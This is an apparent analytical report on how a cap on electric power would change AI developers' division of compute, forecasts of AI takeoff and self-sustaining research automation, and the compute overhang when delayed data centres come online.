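To learn whether that holds for large models, researchers would also have to test the winning methods, and some that had looked unpromising, in much larger runs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could carry it out.

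## How a fixed power budget is divided between uses

How much a developer under a power cap can gain by moving power between uses depends on how it divides the supply now.

### Where the computing goes now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same 8-bit speed. Much less is known about how each developer splits that capacity between uses. The last column of the table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

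| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Division between uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About half for research and training, half for users |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Perhaps 1 million for research and training, on weak evidence |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Most spending on research and training |
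| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Unknown |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Unknown |

Final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If OpenAI's share was still 10% in 2025, it spent about 50% of its compute budget that year on serving users, 45% on experiments and other research, and 5% on final runs.

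These are shares of money, which may differ from shares of power or of useful work. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the budget.

Anthropic's share for customers looks smaller than OpenAI's. Its computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is 27% of the bill, or more if Anthropic books the cost of free users elsewhere. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the whole bill, so it probably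 includes other research costs.)

No developer publishes the share that goes to running automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list it as "No data available" in a table of the data needed to judge whether AI progress can sustain itself. It can be roughly estimated for OpenAI from the company's spending figures. OpenAI's researchers each used an average of at least $940 of inference a day in August, at public prices. Assuming there were 2,000 of them, that comes to about $700 million a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If research and training again take half of that, agents would account for about 3% of that half.

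The guess could easily be several times too high or too low, because public prices include profit and $940 is a minimum. But a low figure fits OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less.

### Dividing one gigawatt

If a developer with 1 GW divided its power in roughly the same proportions as OpenAI's spending, 500 MW would go to serving customers, 50 MW to final training runs, and 450 MW to research. On Rubin chips, 50 MW could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine days.

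The 450 MW has to power both thinking and experiments. People still do much of the thinking today, but this calculation assumes that AI does all of it. Ho and Whitfill's formula for research input, L^(1−ε) × K^ε, is a Cobb–Douglas function, so research goes fastest when each input's share of the power equals its exponent. They set the exponent on compute at two-thirds, which means 300 MW for experiments and 150 MW for automated researchers. At 5 to 10 million agent-days per gigawatt, the researchers' 150 MW supplies roughly 0.75 to 1.5 million agent-days of work a day.

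Now suppose that better software lets each automated researcher run on a tenth of the power, while experiments need as much as before. The best new split is

new ratio = old ratio × c^(σ−1),

where the ratio is the power for researchers divided by the power for experiments, c is how many times cheaper thinking has become relative to experiments (here 10), and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula comes from moving power between the two uses until one more megawatt would be worth the same in either.

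Every row of the table starts from a split of 150 MW and 300 MW, and assumes that this was the best split before the power needed for thinking fell. The values of σ other than 1 come from the disputed estimates in the previous section. The last two columns give the pace of research as a multiple of its starting level.

| σ | Power for researchers | Power for experiments | Pace with the old split | Pace with the best split |
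|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 MW | 429 MW | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 0.71 | 93 MW | 357 MW | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 150 MW | 300 MW | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 2.58 | 428 MW | 22 MW | 3.18 | 5.15 |

When thinking and experiments are complements, reducing the power needed for thinking shifts power towards experiments. If every idea needs one test and the developer already has as many ideas as it can test, producing ten times as many ideas is useless without more tests. So when thinking becomes ten times more efficient, the developer does better to keep generating ideas at about the old rate, which now takes a tenth of the power, and use most of the power saved for tests.

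When reasoning and experiments are substitutes, power shifts from experiments to reasoning as reasoning becomes more efficient. A researcher who wants to know whether a method works can reason it through or run it, and will choose whichever uses less power for the same answer. If reasoning needs only a tenth as much power as before, researchers will use it to answer many questions that would previously have justified an experiment.

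Cobb–Douglas lies exactly between these cases. If thinking takes a tenth as much power per unit, the developer wants ten times as much of it, so the total power it uses for thinking doesn't change.

A developer that doesn't know σ loses little by keeping its old split if the true value is near 1. At σ = 0.71, the best split is only about 5% faster than the old one. The loss becomes large at extreme values of σ. If new software makes thinking and experiments more efficient by the same factor, c is 1 and the best split doesn't change, whatever σ is.

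### What more thinking bought in one test

*TasteVal*, a benchmark that measures how well models choose experiments, includes a small test of this tradeoff. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, then in a fourth setting where it had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its experimental efficiency rose across the four settings. The fourth was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total.

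The extra thinking changed how the model worked. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. Still, the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the test doesn't rule out that the extra tokens had no benefit.

This looks like a bad bargain financially. The extra spending comes to roughly $140 a run, based on Jaffe and Sherburn's cost figures. A 1.38-fold gain means reaching the same score in 29 hours of chip time instead of 40, and at their price of $2.50 an hour, the 11 hours saved are worth about $28.

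The comparison may reverse when measured in electricity. An H100 and its share of the rest of the site draw about 1.7 kW, so 11 hours use about 18 kWh. By the earlier estimates for coding agents, a day's work costs $116 and uses 2.4 to 5.3 kWh with a frontier model, so $140 of tokens would use 3 to 6 kWh. The token estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, and newer chips would run the same experiments on little more than half the power, so the electricity saving could be anything from large to slightly negative. But a dollar of tokens probably uses much less electricity than a dollar of chip rental, so prices are a poor guide to how a developer short of power should divide it.

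The benchmark also leaves out some of the power that thinking would use at a full site. It counts chip time only while the chip is busy, so it doesn't count the time a chip spends waiting for the model to decide what to do next. At a full site, the idle chip would take up capacity unless another experiment could use it. The measured gain is also in time on a single chip, which Jaffe and Sherburn warn is not interchangeable with a saving in the number of chips. A longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

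### Taking power from customers

A developer can also enlarge the whole research budget by serving fewer customers. If customers use a share s of its power, cutting them off entirely multiplies the power left for everything else by

1 ÷ (1 − s).

That is a factor of 2 for OpenAI's 2025 split and about 1.4 for Anthropic's in early 2026.

The automated workforce could grow by much more. In the 1 GW example, giving all 500 MW to automated researchers would raise their power from 150 to 650 MW, a 4.3-fold increase. But under the Cobb–Douglas rule, research would be only 1.6 times faster, because experiments would still have 300 MW. Dividing the 500 MW between researchers and experiments in the old proportions would make research 2.1 times faster. Both figures ignore duplicated work. If λ, the exponent for parallel effort, were 0.6, the second speedup would fall from 2.1 to about 1.6 times.

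AI labs inside larger companies could also draw on the computing power their parent companies use for other purposes. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used about half of Google's AI computing power in 2025, and that Meta's lab used about half of Meta's. Google rents much of the rest to cloud customers, and Meta uses the rest to recommend posts and advertisements. Either company could roughly double its lab's supply by giving it the other half, but this would seriously harm the company's main business.

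Anthropic would lose almost all of its income if it stopped serving customers to free power for other uses. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and brought in $16.28 billion from them. It would also still have to pay most of its computing bills, because 70% of its $630 billion in computing contracts, about $441 billion, is non-cancellable, as Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

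Anthropic could nevertheless pay for a short diversion. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, so at that rate its reserves would cover computing alone for more than five years. But the computing bill will rise steeply, and the reserves amount to little more than a quarter of its non-cancellable commitments. A developer without customers would also struggle to buy more efficient chips, since replacing a third of those at a 1 GW site would cost around $7 billion a year.

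Diverting only part of the power would cost much less per megawatt. A developer could first take power from free users or from customers who pay little for the power they use, and raise prices for the rest. If the cap applied to every developer, customers would have few alternatives and prices would probably rise anyway. Higher prices would offset some of the lost revenue, but each megawatt still serving customers would earn more, so diverting it would cost more.

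Diverting power from customers to research gives a developer only a one-time boost, because eventually customers have no power left to divert. In the growth equation, diversion raises k, the number of automated researchers at a given level of software quality. This makes software improve faster by a fixed factor of k^λ, but it doesn't change λ or β, which determine whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If progress would have slowed down without diversion, it still slows down, but from a faster starting pace. If progress does accelerate, diversion makes every later doubling happen earlier, so a developer would be most tempted to divert power if it believed that acceleration was close.

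### Which chips can move

Developers do not control all the chips that run their models. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to the models through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign the chips used for this to research. These chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Microsoft's chips for running OpenAI models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own supply, but the table above probably leaves them out, so they don't add to the amount OpenAI could divert to research.

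Different kinds of chip are a further obstacle, because programs tuned for one kind need work before they run well on another. About half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the rest to chips from Google and Nvidia. Anthropic now has software that assigns jobs across these chips and AMD's, but it took years of heavy investment to build, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

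Servers that answer customers' questions can most easily be switched to running automated researchers. Both uses run the same kind of model in the same way, so the servers already have suitable memory and software. Generating synthetic data is similar, and so is much of reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its time producing attempts at tasks. Small experiments that need only a few chips could also run on most of these servers.

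Large training experiments are much harder to move. They need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast links, whereas a company can serve customers from many separate groups of machines, some far apart. Developers can spread one run over several sites, but only if they design the run for it and have fast connections between the sites. Power that a developer takes from customers is therefore easiest to use for more thinking, even if its researchers need large experiments more.

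## How a power ceiling changes takeoff forecasts

Takeoff forecasts estimate how quickly AI will go from helping human researchers to far surpassing them. They usually assume that computing power keeps growing. A power cap removes much of that growth, and its effect depends on when it starts to limit computing power. If people still do much of the research at that point, the cap slows progress toward automating it. If AI already does nearly all of it, the outcome depends on whether software progress can sustain itself on the computing power already in place.

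### A cap that binds before automation

The time horizons of the best models have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli's central estimate attributes 46% of that growth to software. Suppose that hardware stops growing altogether while software keeps contributing as much as before. Horizons then grow at 46% of the old rate, and the doubling time becomes

131 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 285 days.

Tadepalli's range for the software share, 31% to 71%, gives anything from 185 to 423 days.

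This is too pessimistic about hardware, because chips can still improve under a power cap. A site that replaces a third of its chips each year would gain about 30% more computation annually. This is also too optimistic about software, because researchers made those software gains while their supply of experimental compute was growing.

A second calculation estimates how much software progress might slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year in the staff of frontier developers and 3.3-fold in the world's stock of AI chips. Take 2.4-fold for staff, give staff and chips equal weight, and measure growth in log points, where 0.69 is a doubling. Research input then grows by

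½ ln 2.4 + ½ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.03 log points a year.

If chip growth falls to 1.3-fold, this becomes

½ ln 2.4 + ½ ln 1.3 ≈ 0.57 log points a year,

a cut of 45%. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute, the cut would be 57%. Both versions assume that companies keep hiring at the same rate and that AI adds no labour of its own.

Software growth responds only gradually to changes in research input, because researchers keep all the chips they had when the cap began. If returns to software research are exactly 1, the yearly improvement in software efficiency falls from 2.8-fold to about 1.8-fold. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is also 1, half of that slowdown happens in about nine months.

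The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that training compute previously grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the four- to fivefold range that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Assumption | Doubling time of horizons | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 131 days | 14 months |
| Training compute grows 1.3-fold a year, software keeps its pace | 236 days | 26 months |
| No hardware growth, software keeps its pace | 285 days | 31 months |
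| Training compute grows 1.3-fold a year, software slows by 45% | 377 days | 41 months |
| Software slows as much as training compute does | 751 days | 6.8 years |

A tenfold rise would take a model from 16-hour tasks, which Claude Mythos Preview could already do in the spring of 2026, to tasks that take about a month of full-time work. In the fourth row, the cap delays this by a little over two years.

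The last row is for readers who think that software progress mostly comes from scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues describe an even more extreme case, in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only up to the level that training compute can exploit. If T stops growing, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. They offer this as a limiting case, and they also give a reason to doubt it. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and with fixed hardware they would look for different ones.

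### How much of the research AI already does

The table leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which is no longer small. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. It is also the source of the 26% figure for work that Anthropic's Claude does with only high-level supervision. That share was below 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

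The 26% is the share of work at the second-highest of the scale's six levels. No work reached the top level, where AI needs no human involvement, but more than 90% was at least collaborative. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the levels. So the company's own model graded how much of the company's work it does, and outsiders can't repeat the assessment without the task records.

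Running more agents does not necessarily produce more research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. A developer in this position is short of supervision as well as power, so a modest power cap might slow its research less than the formulas suggest.

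METR, an outside group, has assessed the effect on progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

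METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

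That last finding would matter a great deal for a power cap, but outsiders can't examine it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and, more broadly, most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

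Anthropic's public statements also omitted details from its private report. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the report's private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

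### How much of the acceleration would survive a cap

If AI did cause the acceleration, much of it would remain at first under a cap. With the old pace of progress set at 1, Tadepalli's split for time horizons gives 0.46 from software and 0.54 from hardware. If the pace has doubled while hardware growth has stayed the same, software now contributes 1.46, over three times as much as before. Cutting the growth of training compute from 4.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year would reduce the hardware part to about 0.09, so total progress would be about 1.55 times the old pace.

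Keeping up that pace is harder. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers. Software is only part of progress, so it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Labour is only about half of what goes into software research, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the speed-up needed by now to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

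By the same reasoning, if a power cap cut chip growth from 3.3-fold to 1.3-fold a year, effective labour would have to grow an extra 2.5-fold every year to compensate, assuming equal weights on labour and experimental compute. Self-reported speed-ups at Anthropic rose from about fourfold in March to twelvefold in the autumn, so growth of that size is possible for a while. But such self-reports tend to be too high, and nobody knows how long the growth could continue.

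Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get faster has every reason to buy them more experimental compute, and that METR's finding about *training* compute doesn't rule this out. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

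Progress triples if labour and compute both triple, but rises only 1.8-fold if labour alone does. Once Tadepalli counts a compute increase of this kind, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80% to under half. He infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, so figures for what the company actually did would make his argument much stronger. If he is right, a power cap would leave Anthropic the experimental compute it has already added but prevent the next increase, and future gains in AI labour would raise the pace of progress by much less than recent ones seem to have done.

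A more sceptical reading is that AI assistance contributed almost nothing to the speed-up. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same one-off gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits this reading fairly well, and METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the late-2025 speed-up. Its view that AI explains most of what is happening *now* depends on redacted evidence. If nostalgebraist's reading is right, the 131-day table above is a better guide to the effects of a power cap than the 1.55 figure.

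### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by multiplying three quantities. The loop sustains itself if

returns to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained per log point of effective compute > 1.

The calculation uses 1 for the returns to research, because software efficiency and research input both seem to have been growing about threefold a year. It uses 6.5 for the last quantity, based on the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the test is met if switching to the newer model makes Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

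The dividing line is a 15% increase in research effort per index point. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which at 15% per point roughly doubles research effort. That is enough to produce the next doubling of software efficiency in the same time as the last. With a smaller gain per point, each doubling takes longer than the one before unless people add more staff or chips.

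The estimate of 9% a point for today comes from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Spreading the fourfold speed-up evenly over those 16 points gives about 9% a point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. At 9% a point, a doubling of software raises research effort by only about 48%.

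A loop of this strength still amplifies outside changes. Multiplying the three quantities gives 0.56, so a change that would have raised software efficiency by 1% on its own eventually raises it by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. A cap that slows growth in experimental compute would also, over time, reduce software progress by about 2.3 times as much as it would without the loop. The cap therefore reduces progress most when the loop is strong but not quite self-sustaining, which simple extrapolations miss.

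The 9% estimate needs two corrections, which work in opposite directions. First, the fourfold speed-up is for people's own tasks, and labour is only part of research. If labour has half the weight, a fourfold speed-up just doubles research effort, and each index point has been worth 4.4%. Second, 9% is an average over more than a year in which the gains were growing, so it understates the latest gains. If the rise from fourfold to twelvefold in staff's reports is real, it would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer internal models were no more than about seven index points above Mythos Preview, or between three and four points if labour has half the weight. Anthropic's redactions make this hard to check, but the test's result could plausibly change within one or two generations of models.

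Cunningham and colleagues also describe economic feedback loops that a power cap would break. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. These loops can push the combined feedback past the threshold even when the software loop alone falls short. Under a strict cap, extra revenue can buy better chips, staff and data, but no additional power. A cap would therefore change forecasts that get their acceleration from investment much more than those that get it from software alone.

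Passing the threshold once does not guarantee that progress stays above it. AI may be good at improving only some parts of model training, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. Suppose that a developer needs two processes and that the total cost in compute is the sum of both:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If AI makes the second process vastly more efficient but can't improve the first, the total resources required fall only to what the first requires. If the two processes initially required equal resources, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and to an outside observer it would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

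### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, takes a forecast of the supply of computing power as an input. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments researchers can run, and neither can fully replace the other. Research taste multiplies the value of those experiments, and training compute multiplies the effect of the resulting software. A power cap therefore slows AI progress in this model by reducing both the number of experiments and the size of training runs.

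In a "taste-only singularity", improving taste is enough to make each doubling of software faster than the last, without more chips or coding labour. The probability of this outcome is the model's most informative output about a power cap that binds after automation.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend from their benchmark of experimental taste into the model. The probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They changed only the estimate of taste, so the new date still depends on the model's ordinary forecast of computing power. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that taste on their eight small tasks reflects taste in frontier research, and that a trend measured since December 2025 will continue.

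If the growth of experimental compute falls from 3.3-fold to 1.3-fold a year, taste has to grow an extra 2.5-fold a year to make up for the lost hardware, or double about every nine months. The benchmark's recent trend is much faster, with a doubling every 5.0 months even at the slow end of its 95% interval. The trend before December 2025 would have been too slow.

The choice of measure matters more than the statistical uncertainty. The quality of models' final results is still improving at about the old, slow rate. In the long run, a developer under a power cap needs better results more than it needs to reach the same results sooner. The 88% therefore looks too high, and the original 51% may be the safer figure until someone tests taste on much larger experiments.

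### The time between generations

Many software gains reach automated researchers only after the developer trains a new model, and the growth equation ignores this delay. We can gauge its effect by returning to the earlier example, in which software doubles nine times and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and assuming that the researchers improve only when a new model arrives.

| Time between models | Nine doublings, r = 1.39 | Nine doublings, r = 1 |
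|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 41 months |
| 3 months | 27 months | 49 months |
| 6 months | 36 months | 57 months |

A six-month interval more than doubles the time needed in the accelerating case. It also removes the equation's impossible prediction of infinite software quality by a fixed date, because each generation can make only finite progress before the next one replaces it. The table overstates the delay somewhat, because a developer can install software that lets an existing model run on less compute without retraining it, and can give agents better tools at any time.

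A power cap affects the interval by making training runs longer. A run of 10^26 operations takes about nine days on 50 MW of Rubin chips. If the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year while the computation available from the same power grew 1.3-fold, the length of a run would grow about 3.5-fold a year. After one year, the largest run would take a month; after two, three and a half months; and after three, a full year. Long before that, the developer would have to shift power from other uses to training or stop making its runs larger.

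Ending a training run early sacrifices less model quality when software is improving quickly. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Once these gains shrink, the developer has to choose between training models more often and training better ones.

### When the cap decides the outcome

How much the cap matters depends on how research relies on computing power and on how far automation has gone when the cap starts to bind.

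| How research works | Cap binds before automation | Cap binds after automation |
|---|---|---|
| The best methods need ever larger runs | Decisive: automation may be many years later | Decisive: a burst of smaller gains, then a stall |
| Software improves on fixed hardware, but the loop does not sustain itself | A delay of roughly one to two years for each tenfold rise in time horizons | A jump in pace, which fades towards the rate at which chips improve |
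| The loop sustains itself on fixed hardware | A delay until automation, and little effect afterwards | Nearly irrelevant until software approaches its limits |

In the bottom right cell, "nearly irrelevant" means that the cap doesn't prevent the acceleration, though it still affects the speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that once AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend on how much computing power they have and how quickly they find efficiencies. A developer with half the power would go through the same acceleration later.

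The middle row currently has the best support. The test by Cunningham and colleagues puts the loop below the threshold, and most improvements since the transformer seem to work at any scale. But the evidence is moving towards the bottom row. Only developers know the two inputs that would settle the matter: the gain in research per index point and the use of experimental compute.

Which column applies depends on timing. Benjamin Todd, whose chart Mowshowitz reproduces, extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Forecasters were much more cautious in August 2025. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that effective compute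 would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experts gave a 20% chance.

Todd extrapolates about six months of data over more than a year, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest. Even so, large transformers and gas turbines ordered today may not arrive until 2031. A power shortage that began in 2027 would come when AI research was partly automated and could keep it that way for some time, while one that began in 2029 might come too late to do so.

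## What happens when new power arrives after a shortage

A power shortage ends when delayed sites connect to the grid, and several may connect at about the same time. Some forecasters expect AI to improve abruptly at that point. The size of the jump depends on how much progress the shortage postponed and how much it prevented.

### Algorithmic overhang and hardware overhang

The essay *Taboo “compute overhang”* shows that writers use "overhang" in several ways. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, defines the older idea of hardware overhang as a situation in which developers could switch large amounts of existing hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software existed.

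In an algorithmic overhang, researchers have the methods but lack the hardware to get their full benefit. Let G(C) be the combined gain from all the methods found during a shortage, meaning how many times more computation a training run of size C would need without them. If the largest affordable run grows from C₀ to C₁ when the new power arrives, then

algorithmic overhang = G(C₁) ÷ G(C₀).

A method that halves the computation needed at every scale doubles both G(C₀) and G(C₁), so their ratio stays at 1. Developers get the full benefit as soon as they adopt it. Most improvements since the transformer seem to work this way, but the transformer's own advantage grew in proportion to C^0.39. If researchers found another method like the transformer during a shortage and the largest run then grew fourfold, the overhang would be 4^0.39, or about 1.7.

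AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a broader measure, the number of orders of magnitude by which leading developers could quickly increase their training compute. It also covers chips that owners have bought but can't power, and training runs that developers have put off. Suppose a run would take 12 months on a developer's current power supply and three months on four times the power. If the new power is less than nine months away, the developer finishes sooner by waiting. For a one-month run, waiting helps only if the power is less than about three weeks away. Developers might therefore release fewer large models late in a shortage and several soon after it ends.

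Better chips cause less of a jump after a power shortage than after a ban on AI development. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) describes the usual worry that if governments stopped all progress in AI capabilities for five years, chips would keep improving and the first training runs afterwards would be far larger than any before. One participant in a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk* estimated that a given sum would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause, assuming three chip generations with a fourfold gain each. Under a power cap, the relevant gain is in computation per watt, which rises about 2.7-fold in three years at the trend rate. Developers would also use most of that gain during the shortage, by replacing old chips.

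### Three flat years, then four times the power

Suppose a developer's power stays flat for three years and then quadruples in a day. The developer replaces a third of its chips each year, which doubles its computation per watt over the three years, and its software efficiency doubles every year. The table shows effective compute, as a multiple of the starting level, for this path and for a steady one on which power grows 59% a year and reaches the same fourfold level at the end of year three.

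| Path | Year 1 | Year 2 | End of year 3, before the new power | After the new power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in power | 3.6 | 15 | 65 | 65 |
| Flat power, software keeps its pace | 2.3 | 5.8 | 16 | 65 |
| Flat power, software slows | 2.1 | 4.8 | 11 | 45 |
| Flat power, software keeps its pace, one method that scales like the transformer | 2.3 | 5.8 | 16 | 112 |

In the second row, the developer has already had a 16-fold improvement when the new power arrives. The remaining factor of four comes entirely from the extra power. Just before the jump, the developer is about 11 months behind the steady path, and the new power closes that gap without putting it ahead.

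The third row allows for the experiments the developer couldn't run. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier forecast of slower software progress, with equal weight on labour and experimental compute. Software then improves 5.5-fold in three years instead of eightfold, which leaves the developer 31% below the steady path even with the same power. It would catch up gradually, because it would have more of the easy ideas left.

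The last row adds a method that gives no net gain at the largest run the developer can power during the shortage. When the largest run quadruples, the method multiplies effective compute by another 1.7, so the total jump is about sevenfold. But a developer whose power supply grew steadily would probably have found the same method, and would have started to benefit earlier. So the overhang makes the jump larger, but doesn't necessarily leave the developer better off than steady growth would have.

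Physical computing power would rise about fivefold, slightly more than the table shows, because new sites would open with the latest chips, while two-thirds of the old site's chips would be one or two years old.

### How construction spreads the jump

New capacity equal to three times the existing supply would come online in phases. If there were six equal phases, three months apart, the first would raise total power by 50% and the last by only 14%. The whole increase would take 15 months, with power growing about threefold per year. That is still much faster than the steady path, but researchers would see the effect of each phase before the next one arrived.

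Bringing a site online in phases spreads out the algorithmic overhang too. A method that scales like the transformer gains only 17% when the largest training run grows 1.5-fold. Each phase also lets researchers test their shelved methods at an intermediate size, so they would know better what to expect from the full site.

As soon as a new site's chips work, developers can run more copies of existing models, so the automated workforce grows first. Larger models come later, after researchers have checked their methods at the new scale and finished a training run. A fast builder can shorten construction, as xAI did with its 122-day project, but after a sudden increase in power, users would still see a series of improvements over several months.

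### Chips without electricity

Some of the hardware for such a jump already exists. TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (October 2026) reported an allegation that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites were unfinished and had no electricity. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) put the value of the idle servers at $5 billion.

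Servers worth $5 billion don't provide much computing power by industry standards. The chips for a 1 GW site cost about $20 billion, so these servers would fill at most a quarter of one. At their 2025 pace, the world's chip factories would produce the same amount in about eight days.

Stored chips also lose value quickly when power is scarce. If new chips do 40% more computation per watt each year, a chip stored for one year does 71% as much per watt as a new one, and a chip stored for three years does 36%. An owner who gets a grid connection might therefore prefer to fill the site with new chips. The old ones help mainly if factories can't supply enough new ones right away.

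Servers can sit idle for lack of demand as well as lack of electricity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes sellers struggling to find buyers in late 2026. Falling rental rates are evidence against a general shortage of powered chips at that time, even if Amazon was short of power at particular sites.

Data center delays are common, but many delayed sites have few chips in storage. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported that up to half of the capacity due that year could be late. Microsoft cut its forecast for annual capital spending by $5 billion when construction delays held up the outside companies that supply it with AI computing, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). At least on Microsoft's side, this delay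 reduced spending and did not leave chips in storage.

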